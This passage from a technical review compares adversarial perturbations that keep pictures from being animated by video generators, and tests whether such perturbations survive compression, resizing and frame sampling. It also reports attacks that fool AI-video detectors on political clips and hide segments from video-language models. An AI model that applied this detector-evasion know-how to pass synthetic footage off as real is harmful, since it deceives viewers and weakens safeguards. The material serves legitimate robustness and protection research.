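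| Immune2V | 16/255 | 83.63 | 92.62 | 94.83 |
| Immune2V | 32/255 | 73.58 | 91.71 | 93.42 |

Long and colleagues consider budgets of 8/255 and 16/255 too weak, and the similarity scores support this. But at 8/255, Immune2V lowered the subject's consistency by 2.7 points, while random noise four times as strong lowered it by only 0.4. A smaller budget may therefore make the subject unstable without making it unrecognisable.

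An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared pairs of videos for 30 of the pictures. It rated the subject as less consistent in the Immune2V video than in the random-noise video in 60% of pairs (18 of 30), which could easily happen by chance. It rated the motion as worse in the Immune2V video in 90% of pairs, which is unlikely to be chance.

The same judge also compared the first frames of the generated videos, which look much like the source pictures. It appears to have found the protected frame more distorted than the clean one in all 30 scenes, and more distorted than a frame with random noise of the same size in about 73%. This assumes the first-frame figures give the share of scenes in which Immune2V looked better, the only reading that fits the paper's discussion. The paper defines them as the share in which Immune2V looked worse, but its figure against clean pictures is 0%, which would mean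 the judge found every clean frame more distorted than its protected counterpart.

No one rated the pictures protected by Immune2V, which has a budget of 32 levels. Viewers in the M-Attack-V2 test flagged 42% of photographs altered at half that budget, so many people would probably notice a change of 32 levels.

Immune2V also visibly distorted videos from two older models, DynamiCrafter and I2VGen-XL, which Long and colleagues found much easier to attack than Wan 2.1. Results on older models may therefore overstate how well protection works on newer ones.

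### Making the video stand still

A distorted video can still do harm if viewers recognise the person in it and understand what that person seems to be doing. *Vid-Freeze* (Chowdhury, Bala and colleagues, 2025) therefore aims to stop the movement altogether, so that the model only repeats the source picture.

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested the idea inside Stable Video Diffusion, without perturbing a picture. Some of the model's attention layers only relate frames to one another. Each has a grid in which row i gives the weights that frame i assigns to every frame. They overwrote these grids with 1 in the first column and 0 elsewhere, so that every frame drew only on the first. The resulting videos were still or nearly still.

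Vid-Freeze looks for a perturbation that brings the grids close to this pattern. The same target worked less well on CogVideoX, which mixes space and time in one much larger grid, so there Vid-Freeze minimises the sum of the squared weights instead. The weights in a row always add up to 1, so this sum is smallest when they are all equal. Minimising it spreads attention out, which weakens the links that produce movement. Chowdhury and colleagues found that attention also shifted towards the first frame.

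The experiments used 100 pictures for each model and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The motion score is the average optical flow between frames. People rated, from 0 to 5, how well each method protected the picture.

| Model | Source picture | Motion | Protection rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | Clean | 0.647 | Not rated |
| CogVideoX-2B | I2VGuard | 2.480 | 2.9 |
| CogVideoX-2B | Vid-Freeze | 0.050 | 4.9 |
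| Stable Video Diffusion | Clean | 4.096 | Not rated |
| Stable Video Diffusion | I2VGuard | 2.246 | 3.4 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | Vid-Freeze | 0.168 | 4.5 |

Vid-Freeze removed 92% of the measured motion on CogVideoX and 96% on Stable Video Diffusion, where some of the remainder was flicker rather than movement. With I2VGuard, the motion score on CogVideoX rose to almost four times its normal value, presumably because the software counted unstable distortions as movement. I2VGuard's code wasn't available, so Chowdhury and colleagues wrote their own version, which may be weaker than the original.

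Much smaller changes also worked. A budget of 4 levels was enough to freeze videos from CogVideoX, and some pictures needed only 2. Stable Video Diffusion needed 8 because it adds noise to the source picture, which weakens the perturbation.

LPIPS is the only measure for the protected pictures. At 16/255, it averaged 0.282 for CogVideoX and 0.223 for Stable Video Diffusion. Both averages are higher than for any of the five face-protection methods compared at the start, although the comparison is rough because the pictures were different. Changes made with the smaller budgets would probably be much harder to see.

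A frozen video still looks intact. On CogVideoX, it scored 4.99 for visual appeal, compared with 5.40 for a clean video and 3.66 with I2VGuard. A viewer who didn't know that the model should have produced movement might mistake the video for a photograph.

### Replacing the person in the picture

*I2V-DETACH* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead defines success as a generated video that no longer shows the protected person or scene, even if it looks good and moves normally.

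In the attention calculation, their perturbation lowers the match scores between the video's tokens and the source picture's tokens, and raises those among the video's own tokens. The video then depends more on itself and less on the source, as in the example with frames 9 and 10.

To compute this, I2V-DETACH needs a stand-in for the video that the model is about to generate. It uses copies of the source picture that differ slightly more from the original at each round. If the stand-in were unrelated noise, the model would have few links to the source for the perturbation to weaken, and if it were exact copies, the links would cover too narrow a range of cases.

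Lee and colleagues tested three models on 100 pictures, 80 of them related to people, and set the budget at 8/255. They measured how similar the generated frames were to the source in the features of DINO, an image network, where 100 is a perfect match. The table gives a version of I2V-DETACH designed to withstand attempts at removal:

| Source picture | CogVideoX-5B | LTX-Video | OpenSora 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
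| Clean | 89.17 | 81.04 | 87.30 |
| I2VGuard | 82.99 | 73.37 | 77.68 |
| Anti-I2V | 82.34 | 75.12 | 77.33 |
| I2V-DETACH | 63.33 | 58.94 | 51.40 |

Neither weakening the links to the source nor strengthening the links within the video was enough on its own. On CogVideoX, the standard version scored 65.54. Weakening alone scored 78.24 and sometimes left features of the original person. Strengthening alone scored 72.37, but the example video still showed the source.

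Twenty people rated how faithfully the videos reflected the source picture, from 1 to 5, seeing ten videos per method and model. I2V-DETACH scored between 1.46 and 1.64 on the three models, and I2VGuard scored between 4.04 and 4.13. Participants chose I2V-DETACH as the method that best protected the picture 82% of the time on CogVideoX, 65% on OpenSora and 53% on LTX-Video.

LTX-Video's output collapsed and OpenSora's partly collapsed, but CogVideoX often produced a clean video of something else. Only a viewer who knew what the source picture showed would notice that failure.

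Lee and colleagues also used automatic scores to measure how much each method changed the source pictures. For the standard version on CogVideoX, PSNR was 33.5 dB, a typical change of 5.4 levels, and LPIPS was 0.155. On OpenSora, PSNR was nearly the same but LPIPS was 0.397, so the two scores give conflicting indications of how visible the perturbation is. When they reduced the OpenSora budget to 6/255 to match I2VGuard and Anti-I2V on another perceptual score, similarity to the source was still only 56.5.

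The comparison also shows why an equal budget may not mean an equal change. Anti-I2V limits its perturbation in a different colour space and in terms of spatial patterns. On OpenSora, its PSNR was 25.1 dB, which means pixel values typically changed by 14 levels. That would be impossible if each value could change by at most 8.

| Method | Models | Main budget | Intended result | Who judged the videos | Evidence about the source picture |
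|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vid-Freeze | CogVideoX-2B, Stable Video Diffusion | 16/255 | No movement | People | LPIPS |
| Immune2V | Wan 2.1 | 32/255 | Lasting distortion | An AI model | The AI model's view of the first generated frame |
| I2V-DETACH | CogVideoX-5B, LTX-Video, OpenSora 1.2 | 8/255 | A different subject | People | PSNR, SSIM and two perceptual scores |

No single score can rank these methods, because they are designed to produce incompatible results. A perfectly frozen video repeats the source picture, which is the worst possible result for I2V-DETACH. A smooth video of a stranger would be a success for I2V-DETACH but a failure for Vid-Freeze. The human ratings can't rank the methods either, because raters in each study judged the kind of protection that its own method provides. A picture's owner who is worried about fake actions might prefer a frozen video, while one worried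 about their face appearing at all would want the video to show a different person.

### Separating the perturbation's effect from ordinary failure

Generators bend limbs, change faces and lose objects without any help from a perturbation. A ruined video beside a good one therefore proves little unless the two runs differed only in the source. The fairest comparison uses the same model, settings, prompt and random seed:

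D_t = G(x + δ, p, s)_t − G(x, p, s)_t.

Here G is the generator, x the clean source, p the prompt, s the seed and t the frame. D_t is a difference map of the generated video. It usually needs no display gain, because differences of tens of levels are already visible.

A second map, with random noise n in place of δ, shows how much change any disturbance of that size would cause:

N_t = G(x + n, p, s)_t − G(x, p, s)_t.

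The noise should match the perturbation's average (root-mean-square) size as well as its maximum. Random values spread evenly between −8 and +8 levels have an average size of 4.6, while a perturbation that reaches the 8-level limit nearly everywhere has an average close to 8. Unless researchers correct for this, the weaker noise makes the perturbation's specific pattern seem to matter more than it does.

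A third comparison keeps the clean source and changes only the seed. If the outputs differ as much between seeds as between clean and protected sources, the map can't show that the perturbation had an effect beyond normal variation. The differences of 31 and 36 levels in PRIME's edited videos have no such comparison, so they show how much the results differed but not how much of that difference was damage.

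Even a well-controlled map measures how much two videos differ, not whether one is worse. If a white ball rolls across a dark floor in both videos but is a ball's width further along in one, the map shows two bright discs, although both videos are equally good. If the ball is in the same place in both but breaks into pieces in one, the map may be fainter, even though that video is worse. Researchers need viewers, or at least scores for quality and consistency, to tell these cases apart.

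Looking at the map frame by frame shows whether an effect lasts. With PhotoGuard on Wan 2.1, the map would be bright at the start and fade as the content recovered. With a video that freezes, it would start dark and brighten as the subject in the clean video moved away. Checking this matters most for generators that make long videos in blocks and use each finished block as input for the next, because a fault in one block can carry into all the later ones.

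A researcher can also alter the stored history or another internal code directly and track the effects. This shows how faults spread inside the model, but not that anyone could cause them by uploading a video. VideoGuard altered the starting noise in this way, and Vid-Freeze overwrote attention grids. Both methods then needed pixel changes with a similar effect, which are harder to find because there may be no picture within the budget that the encoder would turn into the desired code.

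The studies vary in how well they rule out ordinary failure. In Immune2V, random noise with the same maximum as the perturbation hardly affected the subject's consistency, so a general sensitivity to noise is an unlikely explanation. I2V-DETACH's main comparison has no random noise, but it includes four other computed perturbations. On CogVideoX, these left similarity to the source between 78 and 86, so adding a perturbation of roughly their strength isn't enough to make the subject disappear.

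Vid-Freeze's comparison has a different weakness, because Chowdhury and colleagues kept only pictures that had already produced coherent, natural movement. A picture chosen because it animated well once may animate less well the next time, so motion could decline somewhat without any perturbation. But that can hardly explain a loss of over 90% of the motion on both models.

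## Whether the effect survives compression, frame sampling and real services

In most of the experiments so far, the model received the exact pixel values the researchers had computed. With a published video, editing software compresses the file, a platform compresses it again at several sizes, and the model reads only some of the frames. In recent tests, ordinary compression weakened faint perturbations but left many of them working, while shrinking the picture removed far more. Nearly all of these tests simulated a platform in the laboratory.

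### Saving the file

An attack may require changing pixel values by 0.3 levels, but an 8-bit file stores only whole levels, so rounding would erase the change. The attacker can instead change about 30% of the values by one level.

Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *CivicBench*, attacked detectors that judge whether a political video is real or AI-generated. Their perturbations made generated videos pass as real or real footage look generated. They counted an attack only if it still worked after they had saved the frames in whole levels. Against one detector, STREAM, changes of one level worked on every clip they attacked. They estimated that the median generated clip needed a change of only 0.08 of a level, far less than the smallest change a file can store.

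Most video files also store one brightness value and two colour values instead of red, green and blue, and keep the colour at half the width and height. This reduction averages out one-pixel stripes that change only the colour. The blue stripes used by Hu and colleagues are mostly a colour change, so they would have to be wider than one pixel to survive. Hu and colleagues chose a regular pattern partly because they expected stripes to withstand resizing and redrawing better than independent noise.

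### How compression treats a faint change

A codec is a method for compressing and decompressing video. Common ones, such as H.264, store a complete picture only occasionally. For each block of pixels in the other frames, the encoder looks for a similar block in a frame it has already stored and uses it as a prediction. It saves that block's position and the remainder (the actual block minus the prediction), rounded to multiples of a quantisation step. A larger step gives a smaller file and a coarser picture.

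Suppose a simplified codec applies the step directly to pixel values, and a pixel on a still wall has the value 120:

| Perturbation | Before compression | After a step of 3 | After a step of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120, 120, 120 | 120, 120, 120 | 120, 120, 120 |
| +2 in every frame | 122, 122, 122 | 123, 123, 123 | 120, 120, 120 |
| +2, −2, +2 | 122, 118, 122 | 123, 117, 123 | 120, 120, 120 |

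With a step of 10, the first value, 122, rounds to 120. The next value, 118, is 2 below the prediction. That difference rounds to zero, so the pixel stays at 120 and the perturbation is lost.

With a step of 3, both perturbations survive, but the alternating one takes more data. The constant one needs no further data after the first frame, while the alternating one needs a remainder of −6, then +6, and would need another for every later frame. An encoder that must meet a fixed file size has to save that data elsewhere, so noise that is unrelated from frame to frame makes it lower the quality of the frames, as Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms*.

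Rounding can also enlarge a change. With a step of 10, a clean pixel value of 124 rounds to 120, but a perturbed value of 126 rounds to 130, so a difference of 2 becomes 10.

Real codecs such as JPEG apply the step to the strengths of patterns within a block rather than to single pixels. In a block of 8 by 8 pixels, brightening every pixel by two levels adds 16 to just one of these strengths. With a step of 10, the 16 rounds to 20, and the decoded block is 2.5 levels brighter. Random changes of +2 and −2 typically change each of the 64 strengths by only about 2, so nearly all of these changes round to zero. Regular stripes are more likely to survive than random noise because their effect is concentrated in a few strengths.

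A step of 10 is realistic. The widely used H.264 encoder x264 has a default quality setting, or constant rate factor (CRF), of 23, which corresponds to a step of roughly 9. Higher CRF values make the picture coarser, and the step doubles with every six points.

Whether a perturbation survives compression also depends on the edges, texture and movement in the same compression block. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) describes video compression as weakening a hidden signal by an amount that depends on the content. The same pattern might survive on a face but disappear from the wall behind it.

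### Survival after re-encoding

Cakiroglu and colleagues tested whether successful attacks still worked after the altered clips were compressed in two ways. The first was H.264 at the default quality. The second imitated a platform's low-resolution version by shrinking the clip to 360 pixels high, compressing it at CRF 28 and enlarging it again. The table gives the share of attacks that still worked. Tau-Anchor is their own detector, which they trained to resist attacks.

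| Detector | Intended result | H.264 at CRF 23 | 360-pixel version |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Generated video passes as real | 74% | 45% |
| STREAM | Real video looks generated | 53% | 20% |
| Tau-Anchor | Generated video passes as real | 84% | 14% |

Compression alone, at CRF 23, changed STREAM's classification of 19% of the clean generated clips and 1% of the clean real ones. Some of the 74% of generated clips mistaken for real would therefore have been misclassified without any perturbation, but almost none of the 53% of real clips mistaken for generated would have been.

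The perturbations probably survive largely because they are stronger than they need to be. If a change of only 0.08 of a level is enough to fool STREAM on the median clip, a one-level perturbation can lose most of its effect and still work. Fooling Tau-Anchor typically took changes of several levels, so attacks on it had less strength to spare, which may be why so few survived the smaller version.

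These figures may not carry over to a full upload. Cakiroglu and colleagues compressed clips already reduced to 11 frames, about an eighth of a second apart, and scaled to 512 by 512 pixels. Neighbouring frames in an ordinary video are more alike, so the encoder can predict one from another more accurately.

In *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) added the same perturbation, of up to 8 levels, to every frame of a four-second segment. They used it to make a frame selector skip the segment so that a video-language model would miss it.

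| Processing | Attack succeeded | Frames selected from the segment, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 0.72 |
| H.264, CRF 28 | 83% | 1.22 |
| H.265, CRF 28 | 82% | 1.28 |
| H.264, CRF 32 | 77% | 1.52 |
| Shrunk to 360 pixels high | 46% | 1.85 |

Using H.264 or H.265 made almost no difference here, although the same CRF number doesn't mean the same quality in both. Shrinking the picture weakened the attack far more than either codec did, because it averages neighbouring pixels.

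Shrinking seems to have removed most of the practical effect, although the paper concludes that most of the selector's ranking stays corrupted. After shrinking, the success rate was 46% and the selector chose 1.85 frames. With the same selector and no perturbation, the six models in the study missed comparable segments in 21% to 39% of videos on average, and in a similar test the selector chose 1.69 frames from unperturbed segments.

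An attacker who expects a video to be shrunk can design the perturbation to survive it. *Protecting Your Video Content* (2025) presents perturbations that spoil a video-language model's descriptions. They still worked after the video was shrunk from 224 to 112 pixels a side, when the calculation of the perturbations had included the shrinking and enlarging. The paper also reports that they survive conversion between file formats, but it used FFV1, a lossless codec, so that result doesn't show whether they survive ordinary compression.

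Cakiroglu and colleagues tried the same idea by testing each candidate change on the 360-pixel version. At 4 levels, they made STREAM flag 38% of real clips as generated, but gained nothing against Tau-Anchor.

Passananti and colleagues saw no effect of bitrate on Gimbal, and PRIME includes measures against compression. The study that changed Qwen3-VL's descriptions with one-level perturbations didn't test re-encoding, so nobody knows how many of those perturbations an ordinary upload would remove.

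### Conflicting results for protected pictures

Tests of protected still pictures have given conflicting results on how much compression matters. In *IPV-Bench*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026) protected pictures at a budget of 16/255, animated them with several generators and compared the results with videos made from the clean pictures. Their main measure, the Fréchet Video Distance, compares whole sets of videos. Two samples of ordinary videos also differ by chance, so the researchers counted an effect only if it exceeded a "noise floor", the 95th percentile of those chance differences.

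They tested compression on the 150 pictures with the most expected movement. Of 15 combinations of method and generator, 12 had no measurable effect even before any processing. The other three gave these distances:

| Method and generator | Noise floor | Unprocessed | After processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mist, Stable Video Diffusion | 12.0 | 14.3 | 11.8 after H.264 or JPEG, 11.1 after added noise |
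| Mist, Wan 2.2 | 13.0 | 18.2 | About 17.1 after JPEG or added noise |
| I2VGuard, Wan 2.2 | 13.0 | 16.2 | 15.7–18.5 after H.264, JPEG or added noise |

H.264 compression lowered Mist's protection on Stable Video Diffusion from 2.3 above the floor to 0.2 below it. Li, Sheng and colleagues say the protection "collapses", but it was small to begin with. On Wan 2.2, most of the measured effect survived.

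*PREEMPT* (2026) found that JPEG compression and blur weakened protection against picture editing relatively little, while cropping and resizing weakened it most. The two studies differ partly in how they measure success. A small loss can push a weak effect below a fixed threshold but hardly changes a score that varies gradually. *PREEMPT*'s ranking agrees with the video tests, in which shrinking the picture also did the most damage.

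How much of a perturbation survives compression can depend more on the type of codec than on the file size. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) compressed face images to between 512 and 1,024 bytes. With conventional codecs, smaller files removed more of the perturbation, and JPEG 2000 removed the most in almost every case. With neural-network codecs, file size made almost no difference.

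### Whether surviving perturbations are easier to see

Designers who want a perturbation to survive compression often make it coarser or stronger. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe face-protection methods that put the signal in patterns JPEG is less likely to remove, instead of in raw pixel noise. These patterns are coarser, so they could also be more visible. *VidDoS* goes further and replaces faint noise over the whole picture with a concentrated patch near the edge of every frame.

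But a perturbation can survive processing even if it is less visible than others. In IPV-Bench, I2VGuard changed the pictures least of the five methods, with a PSNR of 35.1 dB and an LPIPS of 0.093, yet its effect on Wan 2.2 survived all three kinds of processing. Mist changed the pictures most, at 27.1 dB and 0.358, but lost its measurable effect on Stable Video Diffusion.

*Adversarial Video Promotion Against Text-to-Video Retrieval* (2025) describes an attack that pushes a video up the results of a text search. The paper attributes the attack's resistance to JPEG compression and frame shuffling to "diverse but perceptible perturbations". Yet 17 people who knew about adversarial attacks picked this attack as the stealthiest in 43% of cases, compared with 39% and 18% for two rival attacks. The difference between 43% and 39% is too small to be meaningful, but there is no sign here that the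 more robust attack was easier to see.

The attacks in CivicBench changed pixel values by no more than 4 levels. The median PSNR of the successful attacks was above 51 dB at one level and about 37 dB at 4 levels. Viewers in the bird survey almost always missed changes of one level in photographs but flagged most changes of 4 levels. A small perturbation can therefore survive if the model is fragile enough, but a sturdier model or a smaller copy of the video requires a larger change.

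### Which frames the model reads

A ten-second clip at 30 frames a second has 300 frames, and a model that reads two frames a second uses 20 of them. If an attacker perturbs only those 20, viewers see clean video for most of the clip. But if the model starts reading one frame later, all 20 frames it reads are clean. If it picks 20 frames at random, it gets 1.3 perturbed frames on average, and about a quarter of the time it gets none.

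Perturbing every frame removes this risk but gives viewers 15 times as many altered frames to notice. Keeping the pattern constant would avoid flicker, but when the scene moves, the encoder's prediction moves the pattern with it, so the encoder would have to keep correcting for the shift.

Compression can spread a perturbation to frames the attacker didn't alter, because encoders predict later frames from earlier ones. *NetFlick* (2023) studied this effect in codecs built from neural networks. An attacker can't rely on it, because the encoder may correct the error in the next frame.

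Even when a model processes the altered frames, the clean ones may outweigh them. Tau-Anchor averages its features over 11 frames. Cakiroglu and colleagues perturbed three of those frames by up to 32 levels and fooled it on only 8% of 39 clips from another dataset. The older networks that Hwang and colleagues tested were far easier to fool, even with a single perturbed frame. Tau-Anchor's training against attacks probably explains some of the difference.

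Some systems choose frames by how well they match the user's question. In these systems, a perturbation can influence which frames the model receives, as in the test by Cao, Song and colleagues. When they instead took frames at fixed intervals, the perturbation had no effect on the selection.

The model then resizes the chosen frames and may compress them again internally. In *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection*, a video encoder recovered protected scenes, but it failed when the researchers repeated one protected frame to make a motionless video. The encoder seems to need differences between frames, so a test on a motionless clip could make protection look stronger than it is.

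### Evidence from deployed services

Hosseini and colleagues tested a commercial video-labelling service in 2017 and found that it read one frame per second. When they inserted unrelated images at those points, the service labelled the videos according to the images. They recommended random sampling because a predictable schedule allows this attack. They used whole images partly because they expected compression to filter out small changes, so the result isn't evidence about faint perturbations.

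The most direct recent evidence comes from IPV-Bench, which sent protected pictures to Seedance, ByteDance's commercial video generator. None of the five protection methods had a measurable effect on the main distance score. They scored between 5.2 and 5.7, below the noise floor of 5.9, and random noise scored 5.3. Mist reduced video quality, a separate measure, more than random noise did, so it may have had a slight effect, but it also changed the pictures most.

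Li, Sheng and colleagues had no access to Seedance's internals, so the result doesn't show whether the service's processing removed the perturbations or whether they failed to transfer to its model. CAVALRY-V lowered the scores of two commercial video-language models at the same budget, but only modestly, and newer models have since replaced both.

Researchers do not seem to have independently uploaded a faintly perturbed video to a current platform, retrieved the platform's copies and measured the effect on both viewers and models. They would have to check each copy separately, because platforms usually make several sizes. A model could be given a small copy that has lost the perturbation while viewers watch a large one that still contains it.
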